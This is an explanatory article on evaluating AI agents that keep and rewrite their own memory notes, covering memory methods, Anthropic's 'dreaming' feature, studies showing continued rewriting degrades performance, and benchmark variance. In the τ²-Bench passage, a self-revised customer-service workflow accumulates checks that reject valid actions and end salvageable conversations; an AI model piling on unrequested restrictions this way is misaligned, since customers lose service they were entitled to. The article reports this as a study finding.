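# Evaluating agents that learn from their own experience, and testing for regressions after memory changes

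## What changes in an agent that learns while its model stays fixed?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as clicking through a website or writing and running code. Most agents start each task with no record of earlier ones. Researchers and companies have also built agents that keep written notes on past tasks, revise them between sessions and consult them later. These agents can get better or worse at their work without anyone retraining the model. This complicates evaluation, because a test run in March measures the agent with its March notes, which may be quite different by April.

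### Model, context and harness

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights are the numbers inside the function, usually many billions of them. Training sets their values, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once.

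A model's probabilities for the next word depend on both its weights and the text it is given, so changing the text alone can change its behaviour. Suppose the text ends with "Save the report as a". A model might give "PDF" the highest probability. If an earlier sentence says the accounts department can only open CSV files, "CSV" becomes much more likely, even though the weights haven't changed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this way of improving a system "context adaptation". They list among its advantages that people can read the added text, several models can share it, and developers can add knowledge while the system is running.

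A model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that turns it into an agent. It supplies the instructions, provides tools such as a browser or a command line, executes the actions the model writes, and adds the results to the context.

An agent loses its context when a session ends. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) defines agent memory as storage that keeps facts, preferences and past actions across sessions. A developer could paste the whole history into each new session, but on long jobs this would overwhelm the context window, according to Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation. So the harness keeps notes in a memory store outside the context and loads the ones that seem relevant.

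Anthropic defines memory fairly narrowly, as knowledge that comes from experience and survives from one session to another, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of its research. This definition excludes changes to the weights, anything the model picks up within a single conversation, and compaction, where the model summarises the earlier part of a long job to continue it in a fresh context window. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, lists Anthropic's four layers of memory: session logs, notes, organised knowledge such as a wiki, and the text that the harness loads into the context. The session logs are raw episodes, each recording the observations, actions and outcome of one attempted task. The notes and organised knowledge make up the memory store proper.

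### One model name, many systems

These parts fit into a short formula. Let *p* be the chance that an agent solves task *x*. Then

*p* = *f*(*W*, *H*, *M*, *x*)

where *W* stands for the weights, *H* for the harness and *M* for the memory store. The result is a probability because software samples the tokens at random and because websites and other environments vary, so an unchanged agent may solve a task today and fail it tomorrow. Research papers use close relatives of this formula. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, write each single action as *L*(*q*, *M*, *o*) → *a*: the model *L* takes the instruction *q*, the memory *M* and the current observation *o*, and produces the action *a*.

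A model's name normally identifies only *W*. Two firms that run the same model in the same harness have different systems as soon as their memory stores differ, and each firm's system changes whenever it updates its store. *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, describes an example from Anthropic's experiments with the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had to cross a cave from west to east, but its notes placed a building on the east side of the mountain when it was on the west. With that note, the agent fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. In the run with the corrected entry, it went through the cave and reached the city on the other side. This is a single pair of runs, but the difference in behaviour traces directly to the content of the entry.

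*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of chores on websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The agent solved 40.5% of them with no memory, 42.1% with stored raw episodes, 44.1% with stored workflows and 48.8% with ReasoningBank notes, the kind the paper proposes. Small gaps in such figures deserve little weight because most papers on web agents report a single run, as *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. That paper also shows how much the model and harness matter. With newer versions of both, its agent solved 55.3% of WebArena tasks (also 684) with no memory, slightly more than the 53.9% that *ReasoningBank* reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than Flash, with ReasoningBank notes alone.

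### The learning loop

Learning of this kind runs in a loop. Suppose an agent answers enquiries for a small shop. On Monday a customer asks what has happened to her web order. The agent searches for her name and finds nothing, because she mistyped it at the checkout, so it tries her email address and finds the order. The harness saves the whole exchange from this attempt as an episode.

Next, the harness prompts a model to extract a lesson from the episode. The model writes: "Customers often misspell their names in web orders. Look web orders up by e-mail address." This note goes into the memory store. When another customer asks about a web order on Tuesday, the harness retrieves the note and places it in the context, and the agent immediately looks up the order by e-mail address. The note has saved time and perhaps prevented a failure.

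By the weekend the memory store holds half a dozen similar notes, and the harness runs a consolidation, in which a model merges and shortens them. The new entry reads, "Look up orders by email address." This works for most orders, but the shop records only a name for orders placed by phone. When a customer who ordered by phone calls on Monday, the agent searches by email address, finds nothing, and tells him he has no order. A week earlier it would have searched by name and found the order.

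Rewriting introduced the error here by dropping the word "web", but any step can introduce one. A model may misjudge whether an attempt succeeded, draw too broad a lesson from a single case, or retrieve a sound note for a task where it doesn't apply. Extraction is difficult because, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes, the agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. One error can also lead to another, since the failed telephone enquiry is now an episode too, and the agent may conclude from it that this customer has never ordered anything.

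Real notes go wrong in much the same way. Ye and colleagues read a web agent's memories and found repeated advice to use an API, an interface through which programs exchange data directly. The advice was plausible but useless to this agent, which could only operate a browser. The harness had never given that restriction to the model that wrote the notes.

### Three ways of writing memory

Research methods differ mainly in which episodes they learn from and in how a new lesson enters the store.

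Agent Workflow Memory, by Wang and colleagues, learns only from successes. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. For attempts judged successful, a second prompt extracts workflows, which are reusable routines smaller than the task itself. For example, if the task was to buy dry cat food on Amazon and have it delivered, the method would keep the routine of searching for a product on Amazon, with a placeholder for "dry cat food". Each workflow has a description and a series of steps, and each step describes the page, the reasoning and the action. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. In one run, the agent first acquired a routine for finding a place by its name, then extended it to find the place's zip code. In the version that Ye and colleagues re-tested, the harness checks whether each new workflow duplicates an existing one and shows the agent all the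 stored workflows on every task.

ReasoningBank, by Ouyang and colleagues, also learns from failures. A language model again labels each attempt without access to the correct answer. Successful attempts yield strategies, failed ones yield warnings, and a single attempt may yield several items. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a body that records the reasoning. Because the store can grow large, the agent sees only the items from the *k* most relevant past experiences. To find them, the harness converts the new task into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and runs a similarity search. It then adds the items to the agent's instructions. The step that Ouyang and colleagues call consolidation only adds new items to the store and leaves the old ones unchanged. They kept it simple to isolate the value of the items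 themselves.

An agent can regress even when its store only grows. Because only *k* items are selected, a new item that resembles the task can displace an older and better one. The older note stays in the store but no longer has any effect on that task.

Agentic Context Engineering, by Zhang and colleagues, takes aim at the rewriting step. Its authors had seen a model that rewrote its whole memory at every step suddenly shrink it to a fraction of its length, which they named context collapse. Their remedy is to treat the memory as a list of separate entries. Each has an identifier, a short text, and two counters for how often the agent marked the entry as helpful or as harmful. The work falls to three roles, which the same model can fill:

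- The Generator attempts the task and marks which entries helped and which misled it.
- The Reflector examines the attempt and draws lessons from it, if necessary over several rounds.
- The Curator turns the lessons into a small set of new or amended entries.

Ordinary code, not a language model, then merges these edits into the list. Another step compares entries by their embeddings and removes near-duplicates, either after every update or only once the list outgrows the context window. The rest of the memory stays word for word the same. This helps testing because each update comes with an exact list of its changes, whereas after a full rewrite a tester has to compare two texts and guess which of the many differences matter. The edits can still be wrong, though, and a single changed entry, such as the one in the shop, is enough to break a kind of task.

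### Dreaming, a deployed case

Anthropic sells consolidation as a product. In May 2026, it announced "dreaming" for its hosted service for running agents (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). Dreaming works between sessions on the memory stores that agents already had, and developers decide how often it runs, according to the trade publication Techzine (*Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents*).

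Anthropic's product documentation, *Dreams*, explains that agents add notes with only the current task in mind, and over many sessions the memory store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. A dream is a job that takes one existing store and 1 to 100 transcripts of past sessions. It copies the store, and Claude then merges duplicates in the copy, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns found across the transcripts. This takes from minutes to a few hours. The developer chooses which Claude model does the rewriting and can add general guidance, for example to concentrate on coding style, but instructions to change a particular sentence usually have no effect.

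Preferring the latest value makes sense for a customer's new address, but less clearly so for two lessons that seem to contradict each other but are each correct under different conditions, such as searching by name and searching by e-mail.

A dream leaves the original store unchanged, as The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* also reported at the launch, and writes its output to a separate store. The developer can attach the new store to future sessions in place of the old one or alongside it, or delete it. In the formula, the old store, the new store and the two together are three values of *M*, and so three systems that may perform differently. If a dream fails or someone cancels it, a partly written store remains, and a script that doesn't check whether the dream finished could attach that store too. In its launch post, Anthropic let developers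 choose between automatic updates and reviewing the changes before they take effect.

As of mid-November 2026, dreaming is still a research preview, Anthropic's term for a feature it has not yet released in full. At launch, dreaming ran on two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Dreams* listed three, and Anthropic was then asking developers to apply for access. The current version lists ten, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

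### Regressions, procedures and snapshots

A regression is a lower chance of success on a task, or on a kind of task, after a change than before it. If an update replaces memory *M* with *M*′ while everything else stays the same, the agent has regressed on task *x* when

*f*(*W*, *H*, *M*′, *x*) < *f*(*W*, *H*, *M*, *x*)

The definition concerns chances, so one failure after an update proves little. It also concerns particular kinds of task, and an average can hide a drop in one of them. Suppose that four fifths of the shop's enquiries are about web orders and the rest are about telephone orders. Before the consolidation, the agent handles 80% of the web enquiries and 90% of the telephone enquiries correctly. Afterwards, the figures are 95% and 30%. The overall success rate is 82% both times, but the rate for telephone orders has fallen by two thirds.

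A regression test compares the agent's performance with its current memory to its performance with the previous memory. Comparing the agent with a no-memory baseline (the same model and harness with an empty store) is also worthwhile, but it only tests whether the memory is better than none. An agent may easily beat that baseline and still fail at something it could do last week.

A test can evaluate either the learning procedure, which is the set of rules by which an agent records, extracts, stores and rewrites, or a memory snapshot, which is a frozen copy of the store at one moment. The same procedure produces different snapshots on different occasions. Ye and colleagues repeated identical learning runs, each a complete pass through a sequence of tasks, and report that early chance differences could compound into substantially different memories. A researcher who wants to know which procedure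 works better therefore needs to test each one over many independent runs. The shop needs to know whether this weekend's memory snapshot is fit to use on Monday, so it must test that snapshot. If a procedure improves the agent in nine runs out of ten, the tenth user still ends up with a worse agent and can't find that out from the procedure's good average.

Testing a snapshot requires the harness to stop writing to memory during the test. Otherwise the first task may change the memory, and the second task then tests a slightly different agent. Agent Workflow Memory can run with its memory either fixed or changing. In offline mode, the agent derives all its workflows from training examples beforehand and uses the same memory for every test task, so the score measures one snapshot. In online mode, the agent adds workflows during the test, so the score is an average over a series of memories,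 most of which no longer exist when the test ends.

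## Does rewriting its memory make an agent worse?

Memory methods that update after every task rest on the assumption that an update will at worst change nothing. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. (The first author is not the Zhang of *Agentic Context Engineering*.) In their main experiments, they gave the rewriting model successful episodes or correct solutions, so that bad experience couldn't explain a bad memory. The memory usually helped at first and then got worse, and in some cases the agent ended up doing worse than it had with no memory.

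### Nineteen puzzles the model had already solved

Their most striking case uses ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Zhang and colleagues generated puzzles from six families, which differ in the objects the rule applies to, such as the largest object, all objects of one colour, or everything inside a frame. A separate setting determines what happens to those objects, such as recolouring or mirroring. The model answers with a short Python program. Because the researchers know each puzzle's family, they can check whether a note fits the puzzles it came from.

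OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers then had it build a memory from the same puzzles and their correct solutions in two ways. In one-pass consolidation, it wrote its notes from the whole pool at once. In streamed consolidation, it saw one puzzle at a time, updated its notes, and went through the pool ten times. When it tried the 19 puzzles again, it solved 18 with the one-pass memory and 10 with the streamed memory.

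The paper reports the second result inconsistently. GPT-5.4 fails on 54% of the puzzles in the abstract, fails on 46% in the introduction, and solves 52.6% in the figure. The figure's 52.6% matches 10 out of 19, so the failure rate was about 47%, and the abstract's 54% looks like a success rate mislabeled as a failure rate.

The decline doesn't seem to be just an effect of how the puzzles were chosen. The experiment used only puzzles the model had happened to solve before, so the score started at 100% and couldn't improve, and a rerun would produce some failures even if nothing had changed. The one-pass control used the same 19 puzzles, so its score should have dropped for the same reason, but it stayed close to 100%.

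But that was a single run. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, the one-pass memory averaged 70.0% and the streamed memory 55.8%, which are 30 and 44 points short of 100%. One-pass consolidation may do some damage, but the selection of puzzles could produce a 30-point drop on its own. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solves an average of 38.6% of the 50 test puzzles used elsewhere in the study, or about 19 of them, as expected if the 19 puzzles here were simply the ones it solved in one particular run. Selection can't explain the 14-point gap between the two memories, because both faced the same puzzles. The standard deviation between runs was 7 to 8 points, so a gap of 14 over ten runs is unlikely to be chance.

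The researchers also widened the set to 33 puzzles, which they describe as those that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory.

| Memory | Average success per attempt | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass through the tasks | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

Continued rewriting lowered the agent's score from 55.1% to 38.5%. This is better evidence than anything in the 19-puzzle experiment, because the puzzles were not chosen based on either result.

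After the first pass, average success hardly changed, but the agent no longer solved eleven of the 33 puzzles. It solved the other 22 about 83% of the time, compared with 58.5% across all 33 before. The agent had become more reliable on fewer puzzles, which the average didn't show.

Some of the eleven may reflect bad luck. The percentages imply 193 successes without memory on both the 33 puzzles and the full set of 50, which suggests that the 33 were really all the puzzles GPT-5.4 had solved at least once. If it has a one-in-ten chance of solving a puzzle, it will fail ten times in a row about a third of the time.

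### Would the raw episodes have done as well?

A memory can be unhelpful because its source material was poor or because rewriting damaged it. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues put the episodes into the context without merging them into lessons. On the 50 held-out ARC-AGI puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 76.6% over ten runs when it could see earlier puzzles with their solution code, and 70.4% when the solutions were in ordinary language. With a memory it had rewritten after each of 400 puzzles, it averaged 43.2%, a little above the 38.6% it scored with no memory. The rewritten memory therefore kept only a small part of the benefit that the episodes provided.

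The pattern was similar in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Over four repeats, GPT-5.4-mini completed 51.6% of the tasks with no memory and 91.1% with all the stored episodes. It completed 75.3% with Agentic Context Engineering, 69.1% with Agent Workflow Memory, and 57.1% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps rewriting a single document. All three methods were better than no memory here, but worse than the stored episodes they were meant to improve on.

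The table labels the episodes in the raw-episode control "summarized", and for AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, a model first condensed each attempt into prose. The control does not merge information across episodes. The comparison also favors the control, because the table marks a method as beaten if any one of six versions of the episode store scores higher.

Even so, storing episodes didn't always work better. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with Agentic Context Engineering and 59% to 70% with the episode stores. But the same method scored only 60% when it had access to correct answers, so differences of this size may be mostly noise. An agent also can't keep every episode in its context forever, and Zhang and colleagues accept that long-running agents will eventually need some kind of abstraction.

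Their largest decline relative to the baseline comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent must buy a product that matches a description. With Agent Workflow Memory built from 8 examples, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 64% of the sessions. With 128 examples, it succeeded in 20%, the same as with no memory. The agent with stored episodes didn't show this decline. In ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple science experiments in text, scores peaked after about 20 updates, then fell until the runs ended at 100 updates, sometimes to below the baseline. In a different WebShop comparison, workflows raised GPT-5-mini's average reward from 39 to 59 out of 100, while the full set of episodes raised it only to 53.

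### Which part of the update does the damage?

A streamed update can go wrong because the model summarises new episodes badly, bad old notes influence the new ones, or repeated editing degrades the old notes. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes by restricting what the model could see or do at each of the 400 updates.

| What the model may do at each update | Success on held-out puzzles |
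|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep raw episodes | 76.6% |

Banning in-place edits gained 6.8 points out of a possible 33, about as much as the rewriting condition varies between runs. Hiding the old notes as well gained another 20. These figures don't support their conclusion that editing entries in place is the most damaging single step and that banning it recovers most of the loss. At this rate of updating, the influence of old mistakes on new notes seems to matter at least as much as editing. With eight puzzles per update, hiding the old notes no longer helped. The model couldn't avoid duplicating notes it couldn't see, so the store eventually outgrew the context window.

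Fewer, larger updates did better. When the model consolidated 32 puzzles at a time, the average after 400 puzzles was 59.0%, compared with 43.2% for one at a time. Larger batches put more examples side by side and give the model fewer chances to build on its own errors. The 59.0% average was still well below the result with raw episodes.

Zhang and colleagues also let the model choose whether to keep episodes, delete them or consolidate them into lessons. It mostly kept them. According to the abstract, agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate every time. The table of ten repeated runs doesn't show that gap. Agents with the choice scored 49.0% against 43.2% when memory was updated one puzzle at a time, but 39.8% against 47.8% with batches of eight. The abstract's comparison and the table's may differ in which notes the solver could read. In another test,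 the model did nearly as well with stored episodes alone as with both episodes and lessons. With lessons alone, it never beat the no-memory baseline.

Context length can't explain what ruined the memory of the 19 puzzles, because after ten passes one such store contained a single short entry. Long contexts may still do some harm, since models can lose track of details in them. When the researchers filled the context with irrelevant puzzles, GPT-5.4's score fell only 3.6 points as the context grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens. But its score at 99,000 tokens was 28.2%, already about ten points below its result with no memory, so the first 99,000 tokens may have lowered it.

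One experiment reversed some of the loss without changing the notes. It used GEPA, which automatically searches for better prompts, on an agent whose streamed memory had lowered its success rate to 47.9%. The rate rose to 66.3%. The winning prompt was an instruction to treat the stored strategy as a tentative hint and to ignore it if it conflicted with the examples.

### Agents that manage their own notes

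A strong agent might maintain its notes better if it decided how to update them itself instead of following fixed rules. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran four recent models in OpenCode, a harness for coding agents. The models had the maximum reasoning budget and could freely inspect, revise and delete their notes.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
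| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its no-memory level, GLM 5.2 returned exactly to its own, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each finished ten points below theirs. A caption in the paper incorrectly describes every model as finishing at or below its no-memory level.

Measuring the drop from each model's best score somewhat overstates the harm, because the best of several noisy scores is usually lucky and later scores will tend to be lower even if the memory is stable. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its starting score. But luck is a poor explanation for the drop in GLM 5.2, which doubled its score and then lost 11 of its 22 solved puzzles. All four models peaked within the first 128 steps, and a researcher who stopped at step 64 would have reported a success for Claude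 Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2.

The same caution applies to a wider test of seven memory methods, in which Zhang and colleagues measured the drop from the best score to the score after 400 steps. This drop can never be negative, and the several drops below four points are probably not meaningful. The largest was 50 points, for Agentic Context Engineering with GPT-5.4-mini on AppWorld. The same method's score dropped by 10 points with Claude Sonnet 5.

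### How sound experience turns into bad notes

Reading the stored notes, Zhang and colleagues found three ways in which useful episodes turned into harmful advice.

The model may group episodes that don't belong together. One entry in an ARC-AGI memory starts with a correct rule for the frame family, which is to keep the objects inside the frame and delete the rest. It then adds instructions from two other families, to look outside the frame for an object of the same shape as one inside and mark the centre of the inner one. No puzzle in the pool follows the combined rule. GPT-5.4 can sort the puzzles. When it was free to keep raw episodes, it eventually held examples of all six families, although this took 71 steps and 568 puzzles. When it had to write a lesson after every step, it often merged puzzles from different families too early.

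In the extreme case, the memory ends up covering only one family of puzzles. After ten passes through 19 puzzles from all six families, GPT-5.4's memory held only one entry, a recipe for finding the frame, keeping what is inside, and hollowing it out. On a new puzzle where the correct rule was to erase everything of one colour, GPT-5.4 followed this recipe and got all ten test grids wrong. Without the memory, it wrote an eight-line program that got all ten right.

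A note may also lose the conditions under which it applies, like the shop's note that no longer mentioned web orders. In one ALFWorld run, GPT-5.4 wrote the ten original memory entries, and the smaller GPT-5-nano rewrote the memory 200 times. After 20 rewrites, it contained specific advice, such as that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. After 200, this advice was gone, and 21 of the 38 entries included an instruction to always light objects with the desk lamp. That instruction only makes sense when the agent has to examine something under a lamp, as in 8 of the 48 test tasks. The largest of the three models that used this memory went from 41 successes to 22, compared with 19 when it had no memory. Part of the decline may be because GPT-5-nano is a much weaker writer than GPT-5.4.

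A missing condition in a workflow can change an agent's behaviour. One WebShop workflow had an instruction to keep turning to the next page of search results until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable" and no limit on when to give up. In 50 sessions with this workflow, GPT-5.4-mini turned the page 421 times and made 7 fully correct purchases. When the researchers deleted it and kept the other seven workflows, the model turned the page 181 times and made 14 fully correct purchases. GPT-5-mini's fully correct purchases rose from 18 to 23. These are single runs, but the drop in page turns is large and in the direction one would expect from removing the instruction.

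If an agent sees only one kind of task, its notes may fit those examples too closely. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave the model puzzles from one family, it could still solve the puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations. Notes in the household tasks could be just as narrow, even in a run that mixed all task types. One entry about heating objects tells the agent to put the hot mug in the cabinet, although other tasks of this type end at a countertop, a shelf or the fridge.

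Showing GPT-5.4 its failures as well didn't help in the one such run the paper describes. The researchers had hoped the model would use the failures to discard bad notes, but it mistook a recurring bug in its failed programs for a deliberate technique and wrote two entries about a rule that no puzzle used.

Some losses happen in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* describes a case of context collapse in which an AppWorld agent had 18,282 tokens of memory and 66.7% accuracy at step 60. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached without memory. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar collapse in ALFWorld, where one update merged 50 entries of about 48,500 characters into a single entry of 1,960. The largest of the three test models dropped from 37 successes to 24, still above its 19 without memory.

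*Agentic Context Engineering* uses separate entries, which guard against this kind of sudden loss, but the 50-point fall on AppWorld occurred with the same method.

### Forgetting in networks and in notes

Researchers have long known of a related problem in neural networks called catastrophic forgetting. Training a network on a second task changes the weights that the first task relied on, and performance on the first task can drop sharply. A common remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples into the new training.

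Zhang and colleagues argue that forgetting doesn't explain why their agents got worse. GPT-5.4 declined while repeatedly working through the same puzzles, with no new task to displace the old ones. Mixing different kinds of task in one update produced worse notes than keeping them apart, even though mixing resembles rehearsal, a common remedy for forgetting. The damaged memories also contained rules that had never been true, which forgetting alone would not produce.

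New tasks also did damage, so the distinction between the two isn't quite that clear. In a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, the researchers compared a memory built from all the tasks so far with one built only from the current task. The shared memory accumulated overgeneral entries about five times as fast and useless ones about twenty times as fast, as classified by a language model. Switching once between kinds of ARC-AGI puzzle also overwrote some of what the model had learned.

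In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study this second situation, in which an agent adapts to new work and loses old skills. They report losses when the weights change, and also when the weights stay fixed but the memory, the store of reusable skills, or the workflow (the program that arranges an agent's steps and prompts) changes. They call these losses capability erosion.

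Their definition is close to that of a regression, but it covers a whole body of earlier work. Let *R* be the agent's state before an update and *R*′ its state afterwards. *O*(*R*) is its average loss (a measure of how badly it does) on the kinds of task it met earlier, with a weight for the importance of each kind. Erosion occurs when

*O*(*R*′) > *O*(*R*)

Because *O* is an average, it can hide a loss on one kind of task, as the shop's overall success rate did.

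Yu and colleagues explain erosion with a result from calculus. Suppose the agent is at its best on the old tasks, and an update moves it a small distance *η* in the direction *g* that helps with the new ones. The loss on the old tasks then rises by about (*η*²/2) *g*ᵀ*Hg*, where the matrix *H* describes how steeply that loss grows in each direction. A small update can do more harm than a large one if it changes something the old tasks depend on. The result applies to quantities that vary smoothly, such as weights. It is only an analogy for memory, because a written note can't change by a small distance *η*.

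Their remedy, Capability-Preserving Evolution, adds a penalty for disturbing what worked before. If *N*(*R*′) is the loss on the new tasks, the update should minimise

*N*(*R*′) + *λΩ*(*R*′, *R*)

where *Ω* measures how much the update disturbs structures that supported earlier successes, and *λ* sets how much this counts. A larger *λ* protects old skills better but leaves less room to learn new ones. For memory, the penalty discourages deleting or suppressing notes that helped with earlier tasks.

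The experiment on workflows used τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. GPT-5.1 started with a workflow built on simple tasks and repeatedly revised it in response to failures on complex ones. Without the penalty, the workflow kept growing as the model added checks. Each check made sense as a repair, but together they rejected valid actions and ended conversations that the agent could have saved. The final workflow solved 41.8% of the simple tasks and 23.9% of the complex ones. The version that Yu and colleagues had guided with reminders of the original workflow's aims and constraints solved 52.8% and 33.4%. These figures don't measure how much either version lost through revision, because they don't include the original workflow's score.

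A penalty on change might not have saved the ARC-AGI memories. It would discourage constant rewriting, but it could also protect bad early entries. In Zhang and colleagues' ablation, allowing deletion raised success from 50% to 64%, so a rule that protects old entries needs a way to identify which ones helped.

### Cases in which rewriting helped

Anthropic's research of November 2026 is much more favorable to consolidation. In the Pokémon example, a dream corrected the false note. It found the mistake by comparing the notes with the verbatim log of the session, as Qubit reports, and the agent then reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps. The rewrite clearly repaired the memory, though the example covers only one mistake.

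Anthropic also compared how two models take notes in the same game. After about 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written nearly a million characters in 413 files and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Claude Fable 5 had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. According to Qubit, Sonnet 3.7 recorded almost everything and once spent 17 consecutive steps creating and deleting files, while Fable 5 wrote down only what it couldn't read off the screen. Thomas's French article on the research, *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, points out that each model had only one run and that the account of the runs comes from the company that makes the models. Fable 5 is also probably better at the game for reasons unrelated to its notes.

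In a third, larger case, agents running on Claude Opus 5 turned about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought, into a wiki over 128 successive sessions of writing and correction. The wiki became more useful as it grew. Anthropic tested it with 25 questions and a list of criteria for good answers, and answers based only on the wiki went from meeting 13% of the criteria to meeting 48%.

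But the wiki alone did worse than a search of the original documents, which met 53% of the criteria. The two together met 61% and saved about 20,000 tokens per question, according to Qubit. This is broadly consistent with Zhang and colleagues' main recommendation to keep the raw episodes and consolidate selectively.

### Why do some memories improve and others decline?

The answer depends partly on the kind of knowledge involved. A log can settle a fact, such as which side of a mountain a building stands on. But most of the notes that became faulty in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were procedures, such as how to heat an object or solve a puzzle. Getting a procedure right includes getting right when it applies, and a log of one successful attempt can't show where the method would have failed. The shop's note about e-mail addresses had the same weakness, because every web order in the log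 would have confirmed it.

The experiments also differ in how much the agents had left to learn. The wiki started almost empty, and each session could add something from documents that the agents hadn't yet covered. GPT-5.4 could already solve the 19 puzzles, and the stream contained nothing new after the first pass, so more rewriting could add little but could still introduce errors. This suggests that the first few updates to a memory help more than later ones, which fits the early peaks in the OpenCode runs. It doesn't fully explain the declines, though, because agents in ScienceWorld and WebShop also got worse while new episodes were coming in.

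The records available to the model during a rewrite also matter. In the Pokémon example, the model checked an old note against the record of what had happened. In forced consolidation, the episodes behind the old notes were gone by the time the next batch arrived. The model had the correct solution to the current puzzle but could not check its notes on earlier ones. Anthropic's dreams can check a note against session transcripts, but only if the developer has included the session the note came from.

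Stronger models probably help, but it's hard to say how much. In the test of seven memory methods, GPT-5.4-mini fell from its best score by an average of 20 points on AppWorld and about 13 on WebShop, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell by 11 and about 3. Sonnet's smaller drops may partly reflect smaller initial gains. The OpenCode results are less encouraging, since GPT-5.5 had by far the highest score without memory and still finished ten points lower. Those runs didn't include Fable 5 or Opus 5, the models in Anthropic's favourable examples, and the examples didn't involve hundreds of rewrites of the same procedures.

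## Why can one benchmark score mislead when the agent learns during the test?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading each attempt. An agent's score is usually the share of tasks it solves, and readers take it as an estimate of how the agent would do on similar work. This only makes sense if one task doesn't affect another, the order of the tasks doesn't matter, and the agent stays the same throughout the test. Standard benchmarks meet these conditions by resetting the agent before every task, as Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*.

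An agent that keeps its memory between tasks violates all three conditions. With a fixed memory *M*, the score on *N* tasks estimates

(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*W*, *H*, *M*, *x*ᵢ)

If the agent updates its notes after each task, the score instead estimates

(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*W*, *H*, *M*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ)

where *M*ᵢ₋₁ is the memory after the first *i* − 1 tasks. It depends on which tasks came first and on how the agent's attempts at them happened to go.

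Suppose the shop tests its agent on 20 enquiries while the agent is still writing notes. If the first few are all about web orders, the agent may write the note to look up every order by email address, and then fail each telephone order that follows. If a telephone order comes second, the agent may never write that note. The same 20 enquiries can produce different scores depending on their order. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, a 2026 review of self-improving systems, therefore treats the task sequence as part of the problem being evaluated.

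### How much scores vary without learning

Scores vary from run to run even when the harness resets the agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, using three models and two harnesses. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they used. They warn that a reported gain of two or three points may be noise.

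Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this inconsistency task by task. They ran 15 models five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Where the model allowed it, they turned off random sampling, but outcomes still varied, which they attribute to causes such as rounding differences and server load. Their measure of outcome consistency over *T* tasks is

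*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂*ₜ − 1)²

where *p̂*ₜ is the share of the five attempts at task *t* that succeeded. A task the agent always solves or always fails contributes 1, and a task it solves three times out of five contributes 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and the paper's overall reliability score rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases.

Two other common measures are pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k*, the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* is *p*ᵏ. When Ye and colleagues ran an agent without memory three times on WebArena, it solved 54.8% of the tasks on average, 65.4% at least once and 43.3% every time.

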